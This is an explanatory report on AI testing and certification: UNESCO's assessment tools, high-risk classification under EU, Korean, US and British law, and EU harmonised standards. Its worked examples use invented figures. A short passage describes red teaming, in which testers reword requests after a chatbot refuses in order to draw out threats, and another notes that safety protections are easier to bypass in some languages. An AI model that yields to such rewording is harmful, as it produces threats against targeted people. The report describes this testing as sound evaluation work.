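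The first part of the questionnaire covers the basics of the project, in four steps.

1. **Description.** The team describes the system, its purpose and any models it builds on. It also records the sector, the users and whether people can opt out, using categories from the OECD's classification framework.
2. **Proportionality.** The team explains why it prefers AI to other options and whether it considered simpler methods. It also considers whether anyone could adapt the system for social scoring or mass surveillance.
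3. **Responsibility.** The team names the person with the final say and considers whose perspectives its own members lack.
4. **Consultation.** The team plans how to involve the people whom the system will affect, paying attention to those with the greatest need and the least power.

A team should continue only if the Recommendation does not rule out the project, the use of AI is proportionate, and the consultation plans are adequate. The seven sections of the second part cover safety, fairness, sustainability, privacy, human oversight, transparency and accountability, and public awareness. Each starts with questions about safeguards and ends with tables of possible benefits and harms.

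Most of the questions about testing are in the sections on safety and fairness. The team states whether anyone tested the system before use, how it checked robustness, what the results were and how often it will repeat the tests. It reports whether accuracy differed between groups of people, including groups defined by more than one characteristic, such as older women with disabilities. It names the technical definition of fairness that the developers used. UNESCO compares AI with cars and medicines, which must pass safety tests before they reach the public. A carmaker cannot design its own official crash test, but here the team describes whatever tests it or the supplier ran.

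The assessment produces a set of tables in which the team rates the gravity of each possible harm from "moderate/minor" to "catastrophic" and its likelihood from "low" to "very high". The team also records who would suffer, for how long, and how easily the harm could be remedied. It then describes the safeguards and the extreme cases in which it would stop the system immediately. UNESCO provides no formula for combining the ratings and no total above which a buyer should reject the system. It encourages governments to publish the completed assessment.

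The guidance on likelihood lists four factors for the team to consider: the incentives of users, the incentives of developers, national laws, and how well users understand AI. The list is not exhaustive, but it surprisingly omits the most direct evidence, which is how often the system failed in testing. Unless a team connects its test results to its ratings on its own initiative, it could report a high error rate in one section and rate the resulting harm as unlikely a few pages later.

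### Example: ranking welfare applicants

Suppose a city receives more applications for emergency hardship payments than its caseworkers can read promptly. It wants to buy a tool that ranks applicants by urgency so staff can read the most urgent cases first. The details and figures in this example are invented.

The city has trouble with the second step, where it has to say whether the tool could be used for social scoring. Ranking people by rent arrears and the number of children at home probably does not count. If the supplier added police contacts or social media posts, some people would call it social scoring. More thorough testing would not settle this, because the disagreement is about what the term means.

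Other answers are more useful to a tester.

| Subject of the question | The city's answer | What a tester could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives to AI | Urgent cases wait too long when staff read applications in order of arrival | Rank 1,000 past applications with the tool, by date and with a simple points system, and compare how soon each method reaches the urgent cases |
| Robustness | The tool copes with incomplete forms | Remove a document or misspell a street name, and see whether the applicant's rank changes |
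| Fairness | The supplier found no bias | Compare the errors for different groups |
| Human oversight | A caseworker approves every ranking | Insert some plainly wrong rankings and count how many the caseworkers correct |
| Appeals | The city replies within 30 days | Submit trial complaints and time the replies |
| Responsibility | The head of the welfare department has the final say | Check the records, since there is no behaviour to test |
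| Fundamental rights | The tool affects them, but the council considers this justified | Nothing, because this is a legal and political judgement |

The tests of oversight and appeals would examine the city's staff as well as the software, because a caseworker who approves every ranking without reading it provides no protection.

The fairness answer needs the most work. In a hypothetical test, the tester runs the tool on the 1,000 past applications, and experienced caseworkers have already decided which were truly urgent.

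| | Applied in the official language | Applied in another language |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 |
| Marked urgent by the tool | 160 (20% of applicants) | 40 (20% of applicants) |
| Truly urgent | 160 | 80 |
| Truly urgent and marked urgent | 128 (80% of urgent cases) | 32 (40% of urgent cases) |

One common definition of fairness, *demographic parity*, requires the tool to select the same share of each group. The tool meets this definition because it marks 20% of each group as urgent. Another definition, *equal opportunity*, requires the tool to find the same share of the truly urgent cases in each group. The tool does not meet this one, because it finds 80% of the urgent cases in one group and only 40% in the other. The supplier's claim that it found no bias could therefore be true under the first definition and false under the second.

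UNESCO gives both definitions as examples without choosing between them. The city would still reveal the problem if it answered UNESCO's question about accuracy honestly, because the tool classifies 92% of the first group correctly and only 72% of the second. The city would have to report that difference, but it could decide whether 20 percentage points was too much.

To turn the answer into a full evaluation scenario, the city would need a rule for deciding which past cases were urgent, enough applicants in each group for a reliable comparison, and a pass mark, such as finding at least 75% of the urgent cases in every group. It might also test whether applicants could move up the list by copying phrases that the tool associates with urgency. Another city could also follow UNESCO's method and answer the same questions, but choose demographic parity and buy the tool that the first city had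 rejected.

### Assessing a country's readiness

The Recommendation also led to UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023), which assesses a whole country rather than a single system such as the welfare tool. Assessors find out whether the country has a data protection law, whether public bodies tell people when AI makes decisions about them, and whether courts and regulators can demand information about how a system works. The last point affects testing directly, because a regulator without access to a system may be unable to test it.

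The questions cover five areas: law, society and culture, the economy, science and education, and technology and infrastructure. An independent consultant or research organisation carries out the assessment, with help from a national team that includes officials, academics, companies and civil society groups. They combine written answers with existing statistics, such as the gap in internet use between men and women. Their report describes the country's strengths and weaknesses, and UNESCO uses it to plan its support. UNESCO says the assessment is not meant to rank countries.

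For the questions on certification, the assessors record whether the government keeps a list of certified AI vendors, whether certification is mandatory, and whether it covers ethics as well as technical quality. A foreign regulator could use their answers to find out which countries have a certification scheme, but would have to look elsewhere for the criteria and for evidence that certified products work.

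Chile was the first country to complete the assessment and publish its report. The website of a Latin American AI index, indicelatam.cl, reported that about 50 countries were working with the methodology, while TNO Vector's *The Netherlands scores well on UNESCO recommendation for ethical use of AI* reports more than 60. Both totals include countries that had started the assessment but not finished it, so they reflect interest more than results.

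The Dutch report, which TNO Vector prepared for two ministries, was the first from a European country. It praises the Netherlands for its central register of algorithms, which it says strengthens public trust. Such a register also helps outside evaluators, who have to know that a system exists before they can ask to test it. But this praise is not evidence that the assessment led the government to create the register.

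### Red teaming and training for regulators

UNESCO's most direct work on testing is a guide to *red teaming*, or adversarial testing. UNESCO (2025) wrote this "playbook" with Humane Intelligence, an organisation that runs such exercises, and presents red teaming as a method that people outside the technology industry can use. The guide covers stereotypes, bias and other harms from generative AI. According to The Living Library's *Red Teaming Artificial Intelligence for Social Good*, the guide's worked examples show how generative AI can enable gender-based violence carried out through technology.

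A local women's organisation could use the method to test a chatbot. Volunteers might try to get it to write threats against a female politician, reword their requests when it refuses, and save every reply. People who have dealt with harassment may recognise a veiled threat that an engineer would miss. The volunteers would need a scoring rule and a count of their attempts. A successful attempt proves that the chatbot can produce the threat but does not show how often it would do so in ordinary use.

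UNESCO has also made a podcast series for authorities that supervise AI. In one episode, *Red teaming as a supervisory tool*, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence discusses methods that regulators can adopt with limited resources. These could help a small regulator start testing.

### Self-assessment without a pass mark

The Ethical Impact Assessment relies heavily on people who have reasons to want a favourable result. The officials who complete it may be under pressure to finish a purchase, and the supplier that fills in the technical sections wants the contract. Even honest teams may disagree about whether a harm is "serious" or "critical". UNESCO acknowledges that buyers may lack the information to complete some sections, that the questions are not exhaustive and that severity ratings depend partly on the "arbitrary judgement of project teams".

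The external review that the Recommendation calls for would reduce the conflict of interest. The questionnaire asks teams to check that any outside auditors are independent, but a team can report that it has no auditor and still complete the form.

The questionnaire's breadth also has a drawback. A small agency buying the welfare tool would face questions about raw materials, the disposal of old hardware and public education campaigns, as well as about errors. UNESCO says the level of detail should be proportionate to the project. This flexibility helps an agency with good judgement, but it also makes it easier for an agency to skim the questions that matter most.

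A broad assessment also has advantages, because laboratory tests would miss some serious harms. An institute could measure the welfare tool's accuracy correctly without noticing that applicants had no way to appeal, or that blind applicants could not use the online form. UNESCO's questions cover both problems. Consulting applicants could reveal others that neither the city nor the supplier had considered.

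UNESCO's tools also reach many countries that have no national institute. These countries may face risks that an English-language test does not detect. A November 2026 brief from a United Nations scientific panel reported large performance gaps in many underrepresented languages and found that people can bypass safety protections more easily in some of them, according to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. This evidence supports UNESCO's practice of asking who will use a system and in which language. It also supports testing with native speakers, because a completed questionnaire would not measure the performance gaps.

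The assessment is therefore more useful for deciding what to test than for deciding whether a system is good enough. A government could make it much stricter by setting its own pass marks and requiring an independent test whenever a team rates a possible harm as critical or catastrophic. UNESCO allows for this because it expects each country to adapt the questionnaire to its own regulations. But the more each country adapts it, the less a buyer in one country can learn from an assessment completed in another.

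## Which AI systems count as high-risk

A government that wants to require safety tests has to decide which AI systems need them. UNESCO suggests stricter certification for sensitive uses, and the OECD expects companies to examine systems more closely when the possible harm is worse. But legislatures set the legal definition of "high-risk", and their criteria differ. They may consider what people use a system for, which product contains it, or what the underlying model can do.

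### Use, product and capability

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only the listed uses within each area count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain the list with examples. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but software that only looks for discriminatory wording in job advertisements is not.

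Classification depends on the *intended purpose*, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A system can therefore be high-risk before anybody has used it. Two companies selling identical software could fall into different categories if only one advertises it to recruiters.

A provider can exempt a listed system from the high-risk category by showing that it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or improves work that a person has already finished. Systems that profile people, meaning they use personal data to evaluate them, never qualify. The provider makes the assessment itself but has to document it and register the system, and national authorities can ask to see the reasoning.

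Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, uses the term *high-impact AI*. Under Article 2, a system is high-impact if it may significantly affect human life, physical safety or fundamental rights and is used in a listed area, such as energy, health care, hiring or loan screening. The Korean and European lists overlap, but in the EU a listed system is high-risk unless its provider can justify an exemption, whereas in Korea it must also meet the condition of a significant effect. A Korean company might argue that its hiring tool doesn't meet that condition because a recruiter makes the final decision. According to the European Commission, that argument would not be enough on its own in the EU, because a human check does not change what the system is for.

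The EU also classifies AI by product. Annex I of the AI Act lists existing laws on products such as toys, lifts, cars and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is one of these products or a *safety component* of one, and the product law requires an outside body to assess the product. Some of these laws let a manufacturer avoid the outside assessment by following harmonised standards, but the AI remains high-risk.

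General-purpose models come under separate rules. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the law regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. A general-purpose model has *systemic risk* if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could therefore cause large-scale harm across the EU. The law presumes this if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic computer calculations). The developer must then evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, regardless of how customers plan to use it. Capability also matters in the American government's voluntary testing framework, which applies to "covered frontier models".

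"High-impact" means different things in EU and Korean law. EU law defines systemic risk partly by a model's "high-impact capabilities", while Korea's "high-impact AI" refers to how AI is used. A small model that ranks job applicants could be high-impact in Korea and high-risk in the EU without having high-impact capabilities in the EU's sense.

### The narrower definition of a safety component

The EU narrowed its product category in July 2026. The original AI Act defined a safety component as one that fulfilled a "safety function", or one whose failure would endanger the health and safety of people or property. The Act did not define "safety function". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, explains that this left providers unsure whether the rules covered them and risked making the high-risk category too broad.

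The new definition keeps both alternatives, but a component now has a safety function only if its "intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks" to health and safety. Article 6 now also excludes AI that serves only non-safety purposes, such as convenience, efficiency or quality control, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A product no longer counts if it needs an outside assessment only for reasons other than health and safety, such as radio interference.

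An example from the European Commission shows how much of the old category remains. AI that adjusts a household gas appliance to burn fuel more efficiently has no safety function, because its purpose is to save energy, but it is still a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide. AI that learns when a family is at home and adjusts the heating schedule is not a safety component, because the worst result of a malfunction is a cold house or a high bill. The tester therefore has to find out what happens when the system malfunctions, since the manufacturer's description of its purpose is not enough to classify it.

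The amendment also leaves unclear whether efficiency software counts as high-risk if its failure could damage property without hurting anybody, for example by bursting a pipe and flooding a cellar. The definition still mentions property, which suggests that it does, but the exclusion for efficiency software has an exception only for failures that endanger "health and safety", which suggests that it doesn't.

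AI used for safety in machinery, such as a system that stops a factory robot when a person comes too close, is still high-risk, but its detailed requirements will now come from machinery law. The Commission must add requirements to that law that provide a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, and they must apply by August 2028.

The Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, before the amendment, so they quote the old definition. However, they already interpret "safety function" much as the new definition does. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed the guidelines as a draft after the law had changed. The final version will not be binding either, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

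### The OECD's list of high-risk uses

The OECD's 2026 due diligence guidance lists eight uses that leading frameworks treat as potentially high-risk. The OECD cites the EU AI Act and the G7's code of conduct for the list as a whole but does not say which entry came from which text. The matches below are based on a comparison of the wording.

| Use on the OECD's list | Closest match |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including weapons development | G7 code |
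| Critical infrastructure | EU Annex III, area 2, and the G7 code |
| Access to education and training | EU Annex III, area 3 |
| Mental health advice and companionship, particularly for minors and other vulnerable people | No specific entry in either |
| Hiring and managing workers | EU Annex III, area 4 |
| Access to essential services, including health care and loans | EU Annex III, area 5 |
| Law enforcement and justice | EU Annex III, areas 6 and 8 |
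| Migration, asylum and border control | EU Annex III, area 7 |

Most of the OECD's list is European, but it omits some items from its sources. Biometrics and elections appear in Annex III but have no entry of their own on the OECD's list. The G7 code also includes offensive cyber capabilities, which the OECD omits. The weapons entry differs from the rest because it concerns what a model might enable someone to do rather than a service a company offers.

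The OECD suggests that a company with too many AI systems to examine in depth could screen each new one with a short questionnaire and investigate further if the answers suggest high risk. The company could base the questionnaire on the list, and a match would be a reason to test the system more thoroughly.

### Three systems in four jurisdictions

The table applies the categories to a tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs, a chatbot that offers companionship and mental health support, and a general-purpose agent that works inside a bank. The United States has no high-risk category for AI in federal law, and Britain has no general AI statute. In the EU, the main testing duty is in Article 9, which requires providers to test high-risk systems before release against metrics and thresholds they set in advance. This duty will apply to Annex III systems from December 2027 and to AI in regulated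 products from August 2028.

| | CV-ranking tool | Companion chatbot | Bank agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | High-risk under Annex III, point 4(a). Article 9 testing. | Usually not high-risk. It is if it infers emotions from biometric data (point 1(c)) or is a medical device that needs outside assessment (Article 6(1)). Article 9 testing would then apply. | High-risk under point 5(b) if it assesses people's creditworthiness for essential services. Article 9 testing would then apply. |
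| Korea | Article 2 names hiring, so high-impact if the effect is significant. Article 34 requires risk management and human oversight but prescribes no particular test. | Article 2 does not name companionship. It does name medical devices, and Article 34 would apply to a high-impact one. | Article 2 names loan screening. Article 34 applies if the effect is significant. |
| United States | No federal category. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly independent bias audit. | No federal category. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots requires a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, but no test before release. Medical device law may apply to a product that claims to treat illness. | No federal category. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination and entitles rejected applicants to reasons, but prescribes no AI test. |
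| Britain | No category. Equality law applies, and data protection law requires an impact assessment if the processing is likely to be high-risk for individuals. | No category. A product intended to treat illness needs evidence under medical device law. | No category. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks that use approved internal models for their capital to validate their models independently. |

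The European Commission considers a tool that ranks applicants' CVs high-risk even if recruiters can override it, because its scores are a main input to their decision. A tool that only extracts information from CVs into a searchable database can be exempt. A tool that helps an applicant adapt a CV to a vacancy falls outside the high-risk category because the applicant controls it. One language model could power all three products, so testing the model alone would not show which of them had to meet the high-risk requirements.

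The EU's high-risk category poorly matches the likely harm from the companion chatbot. In its draft, the Commission says that language-based companions are not specifically classified as high-risk, but that one might be if its maker intends it to recognise emotions from voice or video calls. (The draft cites point 1(b) here, apparently by mistake, since emotion recognition is in point 1(c).) Under the draft, a smartwatch that uses heart rate to tell its wearer that he seems bored is high-risk, but a chatbot that gives a dangerous reply to a typed message about suicide probably is not, because typed words are not in themselves biometric data.

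The chatbot could also count as high-risk if its maker intends it to treat depression, because such medical software usually needs an outside assessment in the EU. It could also qualify if it is built into a toy, such as a talking doll. The European Commission counts serious psychological trauma as harm to health, so the companion system might be a safety component if its failure could traumatise a child. A maker that offers the same conversations in an ordinary app and describes them as friendship may avoid all these routes into the category. The OECD's list covers that app, so it is broader than Annex III on this point.

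### One agent, many tasks

The bank agent is the hardest to classify because it has no single use. The European Commission gives detailed examples for credit that a bank could use to work out how the EU would treat each task.

| Task for which the bank intends the agent | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Assess whether people can repay a mortgage | Yes |
| Assess people only for holiday loans | No, because these are not an essential service |
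| Assess a company from its accounts | No, because it does not evaluate a person |
| Detect forged bank statements | No, because fraud detection is exempt |
| Help customers understand the application form | No, because it takes no part in the assessment |
| Set an interest rate using another system's credit score | No, because setting a price is not assessing creditworthiness |
| Assess the person and set the rate in one process | Yes |

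An employee could ask the agent to do several of these things in one morning. The Commission therefore looks at the whole configuration. Linked components that together serve a high-risk purpose count as one high-risk system, even if some would be exempt on their own. The bank cannot avoid the rules by having one agent summarise an applicant's finances, another calculate a score and a third draft the refusal.

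The agent's maker may also face high-risk obligations. According to the European Commission, a general-purpose system is high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the sales material promotes them. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that many providers advertise general-purpose AI for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions, and warns that the standard for excluding such uses may be strict.

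If the maker properly excludes high-risk uses and the bank uses the agent to assess mortgages anyway, the bank may take on the provider's duties, including testing. Under the European Union's amended rules, the maker must normally help by disclosing known failures and giving the bank the technical access it needs to test the agent, unless the maker clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. A bank that ignores such a restriction could therefore have to test an agent that it cannot fully inspect. A separate provision requires suppliers to agree in writing on the information and access that a high-risk provider needs, so the bank might get some of this help by contract.

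### Sharing a test without sharing the category

These differences limit what a common test can do. Suppose several countries agree to test CV tools on 1,000 pairs of invented CVs, identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's. In the EU, the provider could include the results in its evidence for Article 9, and in Korea it could use them to support its risk management. New York City's auditors calculate how often a tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group, normally from records of real applicants, so the invented CVs could add to their audit but not replace it. In Britain, no AI statute requires the tool to have a certificate, so there is no statutory certificate for which passing the test could be a criterion.

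A certification criterion only has legal effect where a law or scheme requires or offers the certificate. Governments could agree on every detail of the test for the CV tool and still disagree about who has to pass it. The chatbot is a harder case, because its maker might need an outside assessment for a version that treats depression but not for one that provides companionship.

Supporters of common tests can reply that a scenario describes a task and the people involved, not a legal category. If the CV tool ranks women lower than equally qualified men, that finding holds in both Seoul and Paris. Each government can then decide whether to require the test, how much difference to tolerate and what to do about a failure. Choong and colleagues' scenarios for financial services, described earlier, began with how organisations use AI, and an evaluator could use such scenarios without first deciding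 whether a system is high-risk.

This reply is persuasive for tests if the countries agree on what they are testing. That agreement is harder to reach for the bank agent. An EU assessor would examine the agent together with its linked components, while an American evaluator interested in frontier capabilities might examine only the model, so their results would not be comparable.

A shared test scenario may be most useful for systems that the legal high-risk categories don't cover. A national institute could test how companion chatbots respond to a suicidal teenager in Korean, French and English, without waiting for a legislature to classify them as high-risk. Parents, app stores and regulators could use the findings.

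## How the EU turns legal requirements into certification criteria

The provider of a high-risk AI system in the EU must show that the system meets Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act and must run a quality management system that satisfies Article 17. These articles are general. Article 14, for instance, requires that people can oversee the system effectively, but does not specify how many of its mistakes a supervisor should catch. EU product laws have left such technical detail to harmonised standards since 1985.

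The European Commission has asked for AI standards in ten areas. The table groups them by article and gives their status in early December 2026.

| Article | What it requires | Areas requested | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | A process for finding and reducing risks, including tests | Risk management | Draft put to public enquiry in May 2026 |
| 10 | Suitable data for training and testing | Governance and quality of datasets | Awaited |
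| 11 | Technical documentation | None of its own | None |
| 12 | Automatic records of the system's operation | Logging | Draft put to public enquiry in May 2026 |
| 13 | Clear information for organisations that use the system | Transparency | Awaited |
| 14 | Effective human oversight | Human oversight | Awaited |
| 15 | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | Awaited |
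| 17 | A quality management system | Quality management | Published in July 2026, cited in October 2026 |
| 43 | A conformity assessment | Conformity assessment | Awaited |

### From request to Official Journal

The process starts with a standardisation request, in which the Commission tells the standards bodies which legal requirements to cover. The Commission sent the first AI request to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act entered into force, and replaced it in 2025 to match the final law.

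A joint committee of the two bodies, JTC 21, writes the drafts. Experts join it through their national standards bodies. Seven Commission officials attend as observers, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act. They explain the law and point out problems, but they do not vote or draft. The Commission later told the European Ombudsman that about a dozen officials reviewed every draft in February 2025 and found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of the standards and how they fitted together.

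Each draft then goes to public enquiry, when anyone can comment on it. The committee works through the comments, and the national bodies vote on the final text. If they approve it, CEN and CENELEC publish a European standard, which at this point is an ordinary voluntary document.

The Commission then decides whether the standard is good enough to support the law. Its reviewers use a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC, and three of its criteria matter especially for safety tests. The wording should leave "no room for arbitrary choices". Tests should be reproducible, so that anyone can verify compliance objectively. Requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it.

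If the standard passes this review, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, with an annex that matches its clauses to articles of the AI Act. The presumption of compliance then applies to the requirements the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to prove that the system falls short. A system that meets the cybersecurity requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act also normally counts as meeting those in Article 15 of the AI Act.

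Only one AI standard has legal effect so far. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, on quality management, on 12 July 2026, and Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 gave it that effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. Its exact effect is slightly unclear because the European Commission's standardisation request describes the presumption of conformity as covering Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act, whereas EN 18286 concerns Article 17. The Commission nevertheless treats Article 17 as a requirement that a cited standard can satisfy.

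### Who carries out the assessment

The next step is the conformity assessment. Some systems need a *notified body*, an independent assessor that a national authority has designated for the job. (A body outside the EU needs an agreement between its country and the EU.)

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Annex III, areas 2 to 8, such as hiring, education and credit | The provider |
| Annex III, area 1, biometrics | The provider, if cited standards cover the requirements and it has applied them in full, and otherwise a notified body |
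| AI in products under the laws in Section A of Annex I, such as toys and medical devices | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body |
| AI that falls under both Annex III and one of these product laws | Whoever the product law requires |

The maker of a CV-ranking tool therefore assesses its own product. It checks its quality management system against Article 17 and its technical documentation against Articles 9 to 15. It also checks that its development process and its plan for monitoring the product match the documentation. The company then signs a declaration of conformity, registers the tool in an EU database and adds the CE marking, which also appears on toys and kettles. If it later changes the tool substantially, it has to repeat the assessment.

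No outsider has to test the CV tool before it goes on sale, though an employer who sees the CE marking might assume that one did. Once the tool is on sale, national authorities can ask for the documentation and order the company to correct or withdraw the tool, but they have to choose which products to examine.

When a notified body assesses a biometric system before sale, it examines the provider's quality management and technical documentation, and it can demand more evidence or tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, the notified body must run suitable tests itself. It issues a certificate if the system passes, so this procedure comes closest to the ordinary meaning of certification.

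Missing standards leave some companies with more outside scrutiny than they would otherwise face. A biometrics provider cannot choose self-assessment without them. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can use harmonised standards to avoid an outside assessment only if it also applies standards or official specifications that cover all the AI requirements in Articles 9 to 15. EN 18286 alone does not cover them all, so manufacturers cannot yet use this option. The CV tool's maker assesses itself whether or not the standards exist.

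The amendments also make the Commission responsible for assessing certain systems before sale. These are systems that need an outside assessment and that the AI Office supervises, for example because one company made both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. The Commission would then assess products against standards it had requested and approved.

### Why the deadlines moved

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, and a year later for AI in regulated products. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Legislators explained in the recitals that standards were late, as were the specifications and guidance that might have replaced them. They added that member states had been late in setting up the authorities and assessment arrangements. They concluded that without the delay, companies' costs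 would have risen too much.

The new dates apply even if the standards are not ready. Under the regulation, the Commission should have supporting measures in place in time, but providers will have to comply without any standard that is late again. EN 18286 took roughly a year to get from public enquiry to the Official Journal. At that pace, the standards on risk management and logging would arrive in spring or early summer 2027, several months before the duties for the CV tool begin. There is less time to spare for the standards on accuracy and robustness, which matter more to a tester.

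Under Article 41 of the Act, the Commission could write *common specifications*, which give the same presumption of conformity as cited standards. In February 2026 it said it had no plans to do so, but would reconsider if CEN and CENELEC delivered inadequate standards. It might issue guidance to fill the gaps in the meantime. The CV tool's maker could learn from this guidance what the Commission expects, but would still bear the burden of proving that the tool complies.

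Products already on the market before the deadline stay exempt until their design changes significantly. For example, a company that lawfully sells the first copy of its CV tool in November 2027 can keep selling that version after the deadline without a conformity assessment. Companies update AI products often, so many exemptions may not last long, but the rule gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline and delay major improvements afterwards.

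The amendments are also meant to increase the supply of assessors. A body can apply once to assess both medical devices and the AI inside them, if the device law provides for a single application. Bodies already notified under product laws may assess high-risk AI for 18 months from 27 July 2026 if authorities have checked their independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, six months before the product duties start. The temporary arrangement therefore mostly helps manufacturers that want an early assessment. If authorities are slow to process the applications, other manufacturers could be waiting for an assessor in August 2028.

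Each designation will list what the body is competent to assess, using codes for product laws, biometric uses and underlying technologies. An experienced toy-testing laboratory might therefore need another code before it could assess a talking doll that runs on a language model.

### From a principle to a pass mark

The CV tool also illustrates how a broad principle becomes a number. Suppose its maker worries that applicants may be left off a shortlist because of their CV's format, for example because they sent a scanned page instead of a text file. The standard's clause and the figures in this example are invented because the standards on accuracy and robustness are not finished.

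| Step | What it asks of the CV tool | Number | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principle 1.4 | It should work appropriately, including in adverse conditions | None | Governments that adopted the principle |
| Article 15 | It must have an "appropriate level" of robustness and be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies | None | EU legislators |
| Standard | The provider must list likely changes in the input, measure the effect of each and set a limit before testing | None | JTC 21 and the national bodies that vote |
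| Scenario | Test 200 shortlisted CVs in four altered versions each | 200 CVs, 800 trials | The company |
| Pass mark | At least 90% of the applicants must stay on the shortlist | 90% | The company |

The first two rows of the table are less closely connected than they may appear. Principle 1.4 and Article 15 cover the same subject, but Article 15 does not refer to the OECD, and the company could comply with it without having read the principle.

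To run the test, the company takes 20 past vacancies with 50 applicants each. It uses the complete product, including the component that extracts text from files, in a copy of a customer's recruitment software. The tool shortlists ten people for each vacancy, or 200 in all. The tester then changes the format of one shortlisted CV, leaves the other 49 unchanged and runs the ranking again. A program records whether the applicant is still in the top ten. The tester also repeats the ranking with no changes, to check whether the tool gives different answers to identical input. All the applicants in this test are honest. CVs with hidden instructions to the tool belong in a separate cybersecurity test.

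| Change to the CV | Applicants who stayed on the shortlist |
|---|---|
| Scanned page | 164 of 200 (82%) |
| Two-column layout | 188 of 200 (94%) |
| Three spelling mistakes | 194 of 200 (97%) |
| Different date format | 198 of 200 (99%) |
| All changes | 744 of 800 (93%) |

The tool passes if the company requires 90% overall, but fails if it requires 90% for every kind of change, because nearly one in five applicants who send a scan would lose their place. The company could defend either rule as "appropriate".

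Article 9 makes the company set its thresholds in advance, so it cannot decide after seeing the 82% that 80% was enough, but it can still choose a lenient threshold. The company must also judge that the remaining risk is acceptable and document its reasons, and an authority could later disagree. Article 13 requires the company to tell customers what level of accuracy and robustness it tested for. An employer could use this to compare two products, but only if both companies had run much the same test.

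JTC 21 could set the number itself. The Commission's checklist is arguably a reason to do so, because letting each provider set its own limit leaves considerable room for arbitrary choices. But a single figure for every high-risk system would make little sense, since 90% might be tolerable for shortlisting job applicants and disastrous for controlling a power grid. The committee could instead write a rule for deriving the figure, such as requiring a hiring tool to lose no more qualified applicants than the recruiters it replaces. It could also write separate standards for particular uses, though it is already late with the general ones.

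### Certifying a provider's procedures

EN 18286 sets requirements for organisations that provide AI systems and does not focus on any particular sector, according to the scope statement in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*. Article 17, on which the standard is based, covers procedures for testing before, during and after development, along with record-keeping, data handling and responsibilities within the company. An auditor could check that the CV tool's maker had a written test procedure, followed it and kept the results. The company could satisfy the auditor with either pass mark, so the standard would not settle the dispute over scanned CVs.

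A management-system standard covers how a provider works, so a company could fully comply with EN 18286 and still sell a tool that does not meet Article 15. EN 18286, the first cited standard, is also an exception to the checklist's preference for requirements on products. The exception is unavoidable because Article 17 places a duty on the provider.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* overstates the standard's effect by saying it "changes everything", but good procedures do make some failures less likely. A company that records complaints is more likely to notice that applicants with scanned CVs are repeatedly missing from shortlists. Procedures also give an authority something to examine when it investigates.

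Many companies already had another management-system standard, ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023. European bodies can adopt international standards in full, and the Commission says it prefers to rely on them where possible. But it concluded that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for Article 17 because the standard's concept of risk and overall objective differed fundamentally from those of the AI Act.

| | ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | EN 18286:2026 |
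|---|---|---|
| Written by | The ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI | JTC 21 |
| Intended for | Organisations that develop, provide or use AI | Organisations that provide AI, mainly high-risk systems |
| Aim | To manage AI responsibly in line with the organisation's objectives | To comply with the AI Act |
| Meaning of risk | The effect of uncertainty on objectives, whether good or bad | The Act's meaning, the probability and severity of harm |
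| Presumption of conformity in the EU | No | Yes, for the requirements it covers |
| Sets a pass mark for a system's performance | No | No |

Under ISO's concept of risk, the CV tool's maker might treat the loss of a big customer as a serious risk and weigh it against the profit from an early launch. The AI Act, by contrast, is concerned with harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, so the analysis has to centre on the applicant who loses a fair chance at a job. ISO/IEC 42001 also calls for organisations to assess the effects of their AI on individuals and society. A company that has done this work for an ISO certificate can probably reuse much of it, but it cannot rely on the certificate to show that it meets Article 17.

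### Private standards and fundamental rights

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations whose standards may affect who gets a job interview or a loan. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in EU politics, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates the conduct of EU institutions. It argued that the Commission was letting private bodies write rules with legal effect without enough openness, and that a few large companies dominated the drafting. It wanted the Commission to disclose the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, publish minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests represented.

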